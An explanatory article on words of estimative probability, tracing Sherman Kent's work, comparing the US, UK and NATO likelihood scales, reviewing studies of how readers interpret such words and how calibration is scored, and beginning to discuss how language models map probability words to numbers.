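# Words of estimative probability and the calibration of language model judgments

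## Probability words, confidence levels and calibration

Words of estimative probability, or probability words, are terms such as "unlikely" and "almost certain" that state how probable something is. Intelligence analysts use them when the evidence falls short of proof, as it usually does. The US and British governments and NATO each have an official scale that ties every approved word to a range of percentages, so that writers and readers understand it the same way. Language models use the same words in answers about medicine, law, history and upcoming events, but they learned them mostly from ordinary prose, which follows no official scale. Researchers therefore have to measure what probability a model's "likely" corresponds to and how often the claims it calls likely turn out to be true. Intelligence agencies ran into the same difficulty with human writers seventy-five years ago.

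The phrase "words of estimative probability" comes from Sherman Kent, who sat on the Board of National Estimates, the panel responsible for the US government's most senior intelligence papers. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) traces his interest in the subject to a paper of March 1951 on the chance that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. The Board had concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days after the paper appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean far lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest were 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

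The misreading at the State Department bothered Kent less than the one inside his own Board. This was the twenty-ninth paper in the series, and he had to ask whether the Board's members had actually agreed on any of the judgments they had approved over five months.

### Kent's scale, the poets and the mathematicians

Kent and a Board colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to assign odds to the words. They began with eleven phrases that seemed to mark different degrees of probability and looked for a number to match each. Kent soon decided this was folly, because the evidence in intelligence work could not support such fine distinctions and no reader would recover them from the words. The second attempt started from the numbers and had five steps. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6; "probable" 75, give or take 12; "chances about even" 50, give or take 10; "probably not"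 30, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" 7, give or take 5.

Kent left "possible" off his scale of probability words. He wanted to reserve it for things that are neither certain nor ruled out and whose odds nobody can estimate, and his first rule was that writers should not attach an adjective to it. By that rule "serious possibility" was contradictory, because the adjective suggests odds and a writer should use the noun only when there are none to offer. Kent's example was an airfield in a reconnaissance photograph. The airfield's existence is a fact, but calling it military is a judgment. If only military aircraft stand on it, that judgment is a good one, and the briefing officer says "almost certainly", meaning about 90 percent. The owners may not have decided whether to lengthen the runways, so the officer can call an extension "possible" and stop there, or be bolder and say "probably".

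Kent's own numbers were slightly inconsistent. His chart centres "probably not" on 30 percent, yet he told readers that "unlikely", which he listed as a synonym, meant odds of three to one against, or 25 percent. He also worried about combining expressions of uncertainty. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, then "we believe it likely" means 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, which hardly any writer of the phrase intends. He chose to take the odds from "likely" and ignore "we believe". He found it harder to describe a 30 percent chance of something grave, because 30 percent is alarming but "improbable" sounds reassuring. His only remedy was to use a few more words.

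Sherman Kent called his opponents "poets" and counted himself among the "mathematicians". The poets thought that writing about human affairs can convey only a general sense of likelihood, and one of them accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. They liked "may well" and "distinctly possible" because such phrases suggest odds where the evidence would not support "probably". Kent called that fudging. He granted, though he deplored it, that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning of even a careful writer.

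Kent never got his colleagues to agree on a vocabulary, and by 1964 he had settled for converting them one at a time. Even the "mathematicians", who wanted to tie words to numerical odds, disagreed with one another. Photo-interpreters used "possible" roughly where Kent would have used "probable", and "probable" where he would have used "almost certain". Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey printed alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions. The quarrel has continued. Heard (2019) began with Kent and the "poets", who resisted such precision, in a review for the CIA's journal of *War and Chance*, a book on uncertainty in international politics.

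### Three official scales

The United States now has a compulsory list of probability terms, an idea Kent gave up on. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to take their likelihood terms from one of two parallel sets, one built on "likely" and the other on "probable". It strongly discourages mixing the two, and a report that does mix them must include a note that the paired terms mean the same. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out Britain's equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, which has seven ranges. NATO's scale has five levels, at least in the publicly available ratification draft of its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*.

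| Wording | US Directive 203 | UK Probability Yardstick | NATO (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" (US also "nearly certain") | 95–99% | about 95% to under 100% | no such level |
| "Highly likely" (UK, NATO); "very likely" or "highly probable" (US) | 80–95% | about 80–90% | over 90% |
| "Likely" (US and UK also "probable") | 55–80% | about 55–75% | 60–90% |
| "Even chance" (US "roughly even chance" or "roughly even odds") | 45–55% | no such level | 40–60% |
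| "Realistic possibility" | no such level | about 40% to under 50% | no such level |
| "Unlikely" (US also "improbable") | 20–45% | about 25–35% | 10–40% |
| "Highly unlikely" (UK, NATO); "very unlikely" or "highly improbable" (US) | 5–20% | about 10–20% | under 10% |
| "Remote" (US also "almost no chance"); "remote chance" (UK) | 1–5% | over 0% to about 5% | no such level |

The US and UK scales agree fairly well at the extremes, but the US, UK and NATO scales otherwise differ. "Highly likely" means about 80 to 90 percent in a British assessment and over 90 percent in a NATO one, so an event at 85 percent is "highly likely" in the UK but only "likely" in NATO. The British and NATO ranges for "highly unlikely" do not overlap either. An event at 42 percent is "unlikely" in the US, a "realistic possibility" in the UK and an "even chance" in NATO. Officials who share reports across these organisations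 therefore need to know which scale the writer used.

The scales also treat the borders between ranges differently. The US and NATO ranges touch, so exactly 80 percent is both "likely" and "very likely" in an American report. The British ranges have gaps, such as the one between 75 and 80 percent, and no term covers exactly 50 percent. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence body that developed the original yardstick in the early 2000s, said the gaps are meant to avoid a false impression of accuracy. The UK government similarly says it prefers words to bare percentages because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data. It also says the ranges follow the average reader's understanding as closely as possible, a claim that surveys of readers can test. Kent would have objected to "realistic possibility", a construction he tried to ban.

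There is no sign that any of the three changed its ranges in 2025 or 2026, although the evidence is better for Britain than for the others. The British page dates from 24 March 2025, and as of June 2026 the UK government had recorded no update to it. The page probably did not change the structure of the scale, since Defence Intelligence was already describing seven ranges in February 2023. ODNI's directive has been amended since 2015, but the amendments were technical and concern an ombuds office and annual training for analysts. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still dated the directive to January 2015, but this is weak evidence because the list omits the known amendments. A standards catalogue marks NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016) as inactive and lists restricted editions from November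 2021 and May 2022, so outsiders cannot check whether NATO still uses the five levels.

Analysts do not always follow a compulsory scale. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, found that they use a wide mix of expressions, leave some of the official ones unused, and may give others a different meaning from the official one. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst wrote that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the Directive 203 framework. The analyst proposes four levels instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. This overstates the precision the US scale requires, since "likely" and "unlikely" are each 25 points wide and only the two extreme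 levels are as narrow as the analyst suggests. The analyst makes a stronger point in recalling debates over "likely" versus "very likely" that would have made no difference to the customer.

The same article contains a small example of the newer problem. Its author gave ChatGPT the four proposed levels and asked how likely a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine was. ChatGPT answered "Possible (30–50%)". The label matches the list, as expected with the list in the prompt, but this doesn't show whether 30 to 50 percent was a good estimate. The article offers the figure only for analysts to debate.

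### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Agencies ask analysts to rate both likelihood, which is how probable they judge an event or claim to be, and analytic confidence, which is how well founded that judgment is. Analysts rate confidence as low, moderate or high. A sentence about Kent's airfield can express both: "They will likely lengthen the runways this year, but we have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on a single photograph."

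The same probability can be held with different levels of confidence, since an estimate of 50 percent may rest on a great deal of knowledge or on none. Anyone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, because further study would not change the estimate. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers may also give each a 50 percent chance of winning, but an hour of reading about them could move one boxer's chance to 80 percent. Under the UK government's definition, analytical confidence reflects the "soundness and stability" of the foundations of the likelihood judgment and can also indicate how susceptible the judgment is to change.

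An American analyst would have to split the runway sentence in two, because ODNI forbids stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule responds to confusion among senior readers, whose questions had revealed the problem when assessments combined the two, according to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government institution that trains intelligence officers. The paper, which covers information up to April 2019 and which ODNI released in 2024, gives two invented examples. It says that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" makes sense when followed by moderate confidence, but that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is nonsensical when followed by low confidence.

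Agencies have found confidence hard to define because it overlaps with likelihood. An analyst with flimsy evidence should not be almost certain, so the weakness of the evidence should already have pulled the likelihood away from the extreme. A low confidence rating then reports the same weakness again. The National Intelligence University says that the factors that matter for one measure matter equally for the other, and that the line between them is unclear to analysts and customers alike. A defender of two ratings can reply that the overlap is only partial. Near certainty does seem to require good evidence, but a likelihood in the middle of the scale is compatible with any amount of evidence, as the coin and the boxers show. A customer deciding whether to wait for more information needs to know how much evidence supports the likelihood.

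Earlier US usage added to the confusion between confidence and likelihood. In the 1950s and 1960s, analysts mostly used "confidence" for margins of error around estimated quantities such as Soviet production figures. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the source material, which is close to the modern separation, but then dropped the system. In 1984, during a dispute over an estimate of Soviet chemical weapons, a committee drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that, despite its name, matched likelihood expressions to ranges of probability. The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons programmes, which preceded the 2003 war and proved wrong, attached confidence levels to judgments without explaining what the levels meant.

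Congress responded in 2004 with a law that required proper expression of uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. It required analysts to state a level of confidence but did not define the levels. Most agencies accepted high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first, while some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Guidance in 2013 separated likelihood from confidence, the 2015 directive adopted the separation, and agencies were still revising their internal notes in December 2018. The National Intelligence University reports that most products appear to default to "moderate". If that is right, the rating often carries little information. The university listed four options for the agencies: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or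 do nothing.

Even the 2015 directive lists what confidence may be based on (the logic, the quantity and quality of sources, the analyst's understanding of the topic) but gives no criteria for a "high" rating. NATO's draft is more concrete. High confidence applies when good information from several collection capabilities permits a clear judgment; moderate confidence applies when evidence is open to several interpretations, or is plausible but uncorroborated; low confidence applies when evidence is fragmentary or sources are dubious. The British method rates each assessment on its information base, its analytical rigour, and the complexity and volatility of the subject, and adds a written statement of where uncertainty remains. Under either scheme, two analysts have a fair chance of reaching the same rating on the same evidence.

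In research on language models, "confidence" nearly always means the probability that a model's answer is right, which an intelligence analyst would call likelihood. Stated confidence is the figure or wording a model puts in its text, and internal confidence is an estimate drawn from its word-by-word probabilities or from how far its repeated answers agree. Both differ from analytic confidence, which analysts rate as low, moderate or high. Investigators can check a likelihood against what happened, but no event corresponds to "moderate confidence", so at most they can check whether judgments rated high are better calibrated, or less prone to revision, than those rated low.

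### Calibration, discrimination and two scores

A likelihood can be checked only if it is attached to a claim that can turn out true or false by a known date. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), a judgment should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. For N such judgments, pᵢ is the stated probability of judgment i, and oᵢ is its outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

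Calibration is the match between stated probability and observed frequency. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if 80 percent of the claims given an 80 percent probability prove true, and likewise at every other level. A single judgment cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. The Soviet Union did not invade Yugoslavia in 1951, but that does not show that Kent's 65 percent estimate was wrong, since events with a 65 percent chance fail to happen about one time in three.

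Expected calibration error condenses the match into one number. The investigator sorts the judgments into groups of similar stated probability, measures the gap in each group, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |aₘ − cₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of judgments in group m, aₘ is the share of them that proved true, and cₘ is their average stated probability. A perfect score is zero. Two studies that group the same answers differently may report different errors, because overconfidence on some claims can cancel underconfidence on others in the same group, and chance alone produces gaps between aₘ and cₘ when groups are small.

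Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that prove true than to claims that prove false, whatever the absolute numbers. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Take every possible pair made of one true claim and one false claim:

AUROC = (pairs in which the true claim has the higher probability + half of the tied pairs) / (all pairs)

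A value of 1 means that every true claim outranks every false one, and 0.5 is what guessing achieves.

Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, or the reverse. If it rains on 30 percent of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do not distinguish wet days from dry ones, so their AUROC is 0.5. A forecaster who says 60 percent before every wet day and 55 percent before every dry one has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated. The second problem is much easier to fix, because anyone who knows the pattern can read 60 percent as "rain" and 55 percent as "dry", while no relabelling can make a constant forecast distinguish wet days from dry ones.

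The Brier score takes in both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. (Some authors follow an older version that adds up the error for both outcomes, which doubles every value.) On the rain forecasts, the unvarying 30 percent scores 0.21 and the rival about 0.26, so the score can prefer a calibrated forecaster with nothing to say over a perceptive one with bad numbers. When all the judgments in a group have the same stated probability, the score splits exactly into three parts:

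Brier score = Σₘ (nₘ / N)(cₘ − aₘ)² − Σₘ (nₘ / N)(aₘ − a)² + a(1 − a)

where a is the overall share of claims that proved true. The opening term is a penalty for poor calibration. The middle term is a reward for sorting claims into groups with different rates of truth, which is a form of discrimination. The closing term depends only on the claims themselves, and it explains why Brier scores from two different sets of questions are hard to compare.

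The Yugoslav paper shows that a vague phrase can make any such score ambiguous. The Board members all signed the same sentence but had different probabilities in mind. With no invasion, a forecast of 65 percent scores 0.42, while the member who had 20 percent in mind would score 0.04 and the one who had 80 percent in mind would score 0.64.

### Ten judgments labelled "very likely"

Suppose an analyst working under the US scale labels ten judgments "very likely", and six prove true. The label promises between 80 and 95 percent. The observed frequency is 60 percent, 20 points below the bottom of the range. To compute a score one has to choose a number, and the middle of the range, 87.5 percent, is the usual choice:

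- The expected calibration error, with all ten in one group, is |0.60 − 0.875| = 0.275.
- The Brier score is (6 × 0.125² + 4 × 0.875²) / 10 = 0.316.
- Discrimination within the ten is nil, with an AUROC of 0.5, because the true and false claims all have the same label.

Reading "very likely" as 80 percent lowers the Brier score to 0.28, and reading it as 95 percent raises it to 0.36. All of these scores are worse than the 0.25 for saying "fifty-fifty" ten times. Of the 0.316, about 0.076 is the calibration penalty, and the remaining 0.24 is the unavoidable uncertainty when six in ten claims come true. The reward for sorting true claims from false ones is zero.

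Ten claims is a small sample, though. If each claim independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, six or fewer would still be true about 12 percent of the time. That probability falls to about 3 percent if each claim had an 87.5 percent chance, and to about one in a thousand at 95 percent. Bad luck could therefore plausibly explain the result for an analyst who meant the bottom of the range, but it could not plausibly explain sixty true claims out of a hundred.

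Another defence, unrelated to luck, is that the analyst may always have used "very likely" for things at about 60 percent. The judgments were then sound, but the word conveyed the wrong probability. Or two analysts may have written five judgments each, one using "very likely" for 80 percent and the other for 40. They would expect four and two successes, six in all. Each may be well calibrated by their own usage, but their shared label has no fixed meaning. Or both may have had the official range in mind and been overconfident.

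These are three separate questions, and the record of six out of ten is not enough to decide between them. To find what a word is taken to mean, researchers can ask people or a model to translate it into a number, then compare the answer with the official range or with a human norm, the typical number that a surveyed group gives it. To test consistency, they can repeat the translation across writers, topics and phrasings and see whether the number stays the same. Only calibration requires checking whether the claims turned out to be true. A language model could translate "very likely" as 88 percent every time, within the range set by Directive 203, and still be right on only six of the ten claims it labels that way.

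## How human readers interpret probability words

With enough readers, the average interpretations of probability words follow a sensible order from "remote" to "almost certain". But individual readers differ, and one may take "unlikely" to mean 10 percent while another takes it to mean 40 percent. A human norm does not show this disagreement unless it includes a measure of spread.

### Typical numbers for seven words

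In 1990, the Harvard statistician Frederick Mosteller and his colleague Cleo Youtz pooled 20 earlier studies to produce an often-cited set of norms. The table gives their values for seven words, as listed in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, a 2017 study of national security officials by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser. The figure for "remote" is Mosteller and Youtz's value for "almost never", because they did not cover "remote".

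The spread column gives the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one reader's figure and the average. It comes from a 2019 experiment in which Wintle, Fraser and colleagues asked 924 people to put numbers on four of the words (*Verbal probabilities*). The last column comes from a 2015 study in which Ho, Budescu and colleagues reanalysed answers from more than 300 Americans (*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*). They set the border between two neighbouring words at the number that equally many people had chosen for each word.

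| Word | Average value | Spread | Best-fitting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 86% | not measured | not measured |
| "Very likely" | 85% | 12.9 points | 65–100% |
| "Likely" | 69% | 13.0 points | 45–65% |
| "Even chance" | 50% | not measured | not measured |
| "Unlikely" | 16% | 20.7 points | 15–45% |
| "Very unlikely" | 8% | 21.1 points | 0–15% |
| "Remote" | 3% | not measured | not measured |

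In the averages, adding "very" moves a word about halfway to the nearer end of the scale, so "likely" goes from 69 to 85 and "unlikely" from 16 to 8. "Almost certain" barely differs from "very likely", although the US scale reserves it for 95 percent and above. Wintle and colleagues also asked 809 people what the US terms meant without a surrounding sentence. The answers were again lower than the official range for "almost certainly" and higher for "almost no chance", but they matched it almost perfectly for "roughly even chance". The best-fitting ranges in the table are wide partly because only four words covered the whole scale, with no term for an even chance.

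Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, later surveyed 123 people, and language model researchers have taken human norms from his data. The sample is small but adequate for estimating an average. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 123 answers will typically be off by about 2 points by chance, which matters little when an official range is 10 or 25 points wide.

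The average number readers assign to a probability word depends more on the setting than on the sample size. In the studies that Mosteller and Youtz pooled, "unlikely" averaged 16 percent and "likely" 69 percent. Wintle and colleagues got 22 and 75 percent for the bare words, and 29 and 73 percent for the same words in sentences from intelligence reports. They cite an earlier survey on climate statements, by David Budescu and colleagues, that got 44 and 54 percent. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, put each word in a stockbroking tip and got 48 and 63 percent. Training does not remove the effect. Wintle and colleagues also cite a study in which weather forecasters, who learn fixed numbers for their terms, still translated them differently depending on the context.

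These averages partly test the UK government's claim that its ranges follow the average reader's understanding. They support the claim for "likely", since all five fall within or just outside the British range of about 55 to 75 percent, but not for "unlikely", since only one falls within the British range of about 25 to 35 percent.

### Why "possible" and the negative words cause trouble

Mosteller and Youtz found that the averages for most expressions varied only modestly from study to study, with "possible" as the exception. In its strict sense, "possible" describes anything that is not ruled out, so it fits a 1 percent chance as well as a 99 percent one. In conversation, a listener may reason that a speaker who thought something probable would normally have said so, and therefore take "possible" to mean a fairly low probability. An average over readers who use different senses may not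 match either group's interpretation.

Writers also use "possible" in its strict sense, sometimes right beside a probability word. One of the invented scenarios that Friedman and colleagues gave to officials described harm to civilians as "possible, though unlikely", which makes sense only if "possible" carries no odds. Kent wanted to reserve the word for that use. The 2015 guidance of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which Friedman and colleagues reproduce, similarly groups "possible" with "unknown" and "unable to assess" under the heading "undetermined". A reader who hasn't seen such guidance can't know that the writer meant to give no estimate.

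Readers know that a negative word such as "unlikely" states a probability, but they disagree much more about the number than they do for "likely". The standard deviation of their estimates is about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". Wintle and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment didn't test. One is that "likely" draws attention to the event and the reasons it might happen, whereas "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening but doesn't say what would happen instead, so readers have less to go on. The other is that people notice when something happens more than when it doesn't, so they get less practice matching "unlikely" to a frequency.

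Some of the scatter may have a simpler cause. When asked to put a number on "unlikely to rise", some people may give the chance that the stock will not rise. One person who writes 20 and another who writes 80 could then agree about the stock, but their average would be 50. This would help explain why Collins and Mandel found an average of 48 percent for "unlikely", with a standard deviation of 27 points, which is hard to reconcile with the word's ordinary meaning.

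### Showing readers the official scale

An official scale should reduce the disagreement if readers look at it. Wintle and colleagues tested this with the ranges from Directive 203. They took eight sentences from published US intelligence reports, two each using "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". One stated that the situation in Afghanistan would very likely continue to deteriorate. Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability that they thought the report's authors had in mind.

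The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four formats. The control group saw only the words. A second group could click a link to the full scale, and a third could hold the mouse over a word to see its range. The fourth group saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

The main measure was the overlap between the participant's range and the official one, as a share of the whole span that the two cover together:

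overlap = (lower of the two upper limits − higher of the two lower limits) / (higher of the two upper limits − lower of the two lower limits)

Someone who reads "very unlikely" as 1 to 15 percent, against the official 5 to 20, scores (15 − 5) / (20 − 1), or about 53 percent. Ranges that do not touch get a negative score. The measure penalizes precise answers, since a reader who says 10 to 15 percent is within the official range but scores 33 percent. The second measure, the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range, does not have this flaw.

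| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the full scale | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The formats rank in the same order on both measures, and only the brackets made a large difference. The link and the mouse-over failed mainly because people ignored them. Only 47 percent of the link group opened the scale, and those who did opened it for an average of two sentences out of eight. About 46 percent of the mouse-over group reported using the feature, for four or five sentences. Among these users, the average overlap was 44 percent for the link and 49 percent for the mouse-over. The National Intelligence Council's estimates have carried an explanatory text box since about 2005, and these results suggest that many readers will skip such explanations.

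Even with the numerical range printed in brackets, nearly one in five best estimates fell outside it, presumably because some readers trusted their own sense of the word or the event over the number. The participants were volunteers from the general public, just over half of them Australian, and officials who read such reports every day might do better. People with stronger number skills tended to agree more with the scale, although the correlation was moderate at 0.25.

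Another remedy is to base the ranges on how readers interpret the words. Ho and colleagues scored British and Australian answers about climate statements against two sets of ranges. Between 25 and 27 percent of best estimates fell within the official ranges of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, even though the readers had access to them. Between 41 and 50 percent fell within the ranges that Ho and colleagues had built from American readers' answers. Some of this gain arises because a wider range captures more answers, and "very likely" starts at 65 percent in the reader-based ranges but at 90 percent in the panel's.

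Ho and colleagues then applied the same approach to intelligence terms, using ranges from 34 Canadian analysts and checking them with 27 British analysts. The new ranges again matched analysts' interpretations better than the US and UK scales did. Wintle and colleagues found a closer match between the US scale and the interpretations of their much larger sample of the public. They also object to building scales from average interpretations. Readers interpret extreme words as closer to 50 percent, so a scale based on their averages would have no word for a 1 percent chance, and agencies that deal with rare disasters need such a word.

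### The case for words

If numbers in brackets help, an agency could drop the words altogether, but most have not. People stating a probability usually prefer words, which they find more natural, and many intelligence professionals distrust numbers for subjective judgments. Mark Lowenthal warns in his textbook on intelligence that a figure conveys false precision, and a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate justified its use of words in the same way. An analyst who thinks the chance is somewhere between 60 and 80 percent and writes "70 percent" has claimed more than they believe. A range such as "60 to 80 percent" would answer this objection because it is numerical but still shows the uncertainty.

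Another, less flattering reason is that vague words let a forecaster reinterpret a judgment after the event, whereas a percentage does not. Friedman and colleagues call this "elastic redefinition", a term they take from earlier research.

Friedman and colleagues tested the worry about false precision on 407 national security officials, most of them US officers at about the rank of colonel, and on roughly 3,000 online workers. In the first experiment, participants read proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or help for local forces fighting insurgents. Some saw the probabilities as words and others as percentages. Everyone rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information on a seven-point scale.

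Percentages did not make people readier to act or less willing to wait, which they should do if they create an illusion of rigour. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage case, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, and support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. The other 208 officials supported the proposals about equally in both formats. The online workers' support was 0.45 points lower on average with percentages.

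Part of this caution may come from how the researchers converted words to numbers. They translated "likely" as 65 percent and "very likely" as 80, but ordinary readers take the words to mean about 70 and 85. They also put the "unlikely" harm to civilians at about 35 percent, well above the usual reading. The percentages therefore described a slightly less promising raid than the words did. That alone could have lowered support, and it could also have hidden a small illusion of rigour. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect of the kind the critics fear, but it does not show that numbers make decision makers more careful.

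The second experiment gave some support for using words. Participants estimated probabilities themselves on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. One group answered in percentages and the other chose from seven words. To score both groups on equal terms, the researchers sorted the percentages into the seven categories and gave each category its average value on that question. Brier scores were 14 percent worse for officials who used percentages than for officials who used words, and 11 percent worse among the online workers.

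The gap came from overconfidence. Officials who used percentages gave answers that averaged 26 points from 50 percent, compared with 19 points for those who used words. Most of the gap came from the weakest forecasters. Without the worst-scoring quarter, the gap fell to 5 percent among officials and 3 percent among online workers, and the better half of each sample had no significant gap.

The result also depends on what the words meant to the people who chose them. The seven categories were equal in width, so "remote" covered everything up to 14 percent. Participants may have saved "remote" and "almost certain" for more extreme probabilities, which would explain part of their apparent caution. When Friedman and colleagues used Mosteller and Youtz's values instead, the gap shrank to 6 percent for officials and 4 percent for online workers, but remained statistically significant.

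### The case for numbers

Numbers are clearly more useful than words when a decision depends on more than one probability. In the hostage scenario, it was "likely" that the hostages were at the compound and "very likely" that special forces could bring them out alive if they were. The chance of success is the product of the two probabilities, which is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52 percent, with the percentages from the experiment. With the words as Directive 203 defines them, it could be anywhere from 44 percent (0.55 × 0.80) to 76 percent (0.80 × 0.95). An official who sees only the words might not notice that the chance of success could be little better than even.

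Probability words can also give advice that the writer did not intend. A person who says there is "some chance" of coming to a party sounds more likely to turn up than one who calls it "doubtful", though people tend to hear both as low probabilities. Teigen (2022) concludes in a review, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, that probability expressions carry information about the communicative situation as well as the strength of an expectation. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a control group had given the two phrases the same numerical probabilities.

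Collins and Mandel studied how such hints affect a forecaster's reputation. In their first experiment, 258 people imagined that a financial adviser had told them a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of doing so. Participants imagined following the forecast, learned how the stock had done, and rated the adviser's accuracy, their trust in the adviser, and the credit or blame the adviser deserved.

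Whether the adviser used words or numbers made no difference to how people judged high-probability forecasts. For low-probability forecasts, people judged the adviser who had said "unlikely" less favorably than the one who had said "20%" if the stock rose (by 0.96 standard deviations), and more favorably if it fell (by 0.80). In a second experiment with 601 people, which used 25 and 75 percent, these gaps were 0.80 and 0.46. Earlier studies had found that forecasters lose less credibility when they use numbers, but those studies had tested only forecasts that went wrong.

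Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy, whereas "a 20% chance of rising" is more ambiguous. Participants in the second experiment said that "unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, while the percentage conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation. Once the researchers accounted for how clear the implied advice was and whether it had turned out well, the numerical accuracy of the forecast had almost no bearing on credibility. They propose that experts give forecasts in numbers and make any recommendation separately, with reasons. The evidence comes from a single imaginary investment, but analysts who are supposed to inform decisions without steering them have reason to take the finding seriously.

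Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed the wider research and favoured numbers. They grant that numerical estimates are harder to get from analysts and that readers with weak number skills may misunderstand them, but they argue that training and practice can reduce these problems, whereas the drawbacks of words are inherent. Weak number skills may be less of an objection to numbers than they seem, since they also went with poorer agreement in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, where every sentence used words. The difficulty of getting numerical estimates from analysts is more serious, given how overconfident the weaker forecasters became when they had to write percentages. Friedman and colleagues also favour numbers on balance and think training would correct most of that overconfidence, but they say this still needs testing.

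### The Defense Intelligence Agency's trial of percentages

The most direct institutional test began in January 1976, when DIA put percentages into some of its reports. The idea apparently came from Lieutenant General Danny Graham, who had worked under Sherman Kent and was DIA's director until shortly before the trial. Samuel Wilson, who later succeeded Graham, recalled in an interview for *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) that both men thought intelligence analysts could use numbers if weather forecasters could. Pressure also came from readers, including Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who had complained repeatedly about phrases such as "it is believed".

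The trial covered selected short notices and appraisals and a few longer estimates. Along with its percentage, each judgment carried a letter (A, B or C) for confidence in the sources. DIA then surveyed 750 readers of the notices, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages and said these increased their confidence in the judgments and made briefings based on them more credible. Few liked the letters. Because only 17 percent responded, the answers may have come mostly from people who already had strong opinions. The reported gain in confidence is also ambiguous, since critics feared that numbers would make judgments look more solid than they were.

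In July 1976 DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in the notices. The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably for about two more years. In a 1978 government survey of intelligence users, one group of Pentagon officials singled out DIA's numbers for praise.

Marchio found no definitive explanation in the archives for why the practice ended, but he thinks the departure of its sponsors was among the most important reasons. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor, Eugene Tighe, had doubted in 1975 that explicit statements of uncertainty were feasible or useful. Demand outside the Pentagon was also weak. In a CIA study of April 1977, none of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed mentioned the numerical experiments as an example to follow. Analysts worried that readers would take a percentage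 based on a hunch to be more precise than it was.

Donald Mathis, an analyst who wrote the notices at the time, blamed poor training in some cases and DIA's failure to track consistently whether its judgments proved right. That failure was especially damaging because, without a record of outcomes, the agency could not show sceptics that its percentages were well calibrated.

A Canadian intelligence unit later kept up a similar practice for longer, from 2004 to 2011. Its analysts added figures out of ten to their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Alan Barnes, who promoted the system, reported that staff resisted at first, particularly over percentages, but got used to the numbers and paid closer attention to their judgments. DIA, by contrast, stated in a January 2015 note on analytic tradecraft that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages in its products" to express likelihood.

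## What numbers language models attach to probability words

Researchers test how a language model interprets a probability word much as they test human readers. They put the word in a prompt, ask for a number from 0 to 100, collect several answers, and compare the average with a human norm. If a model's answers for "likely" average 72 and people's average 69, the model interprets the word about as people do.

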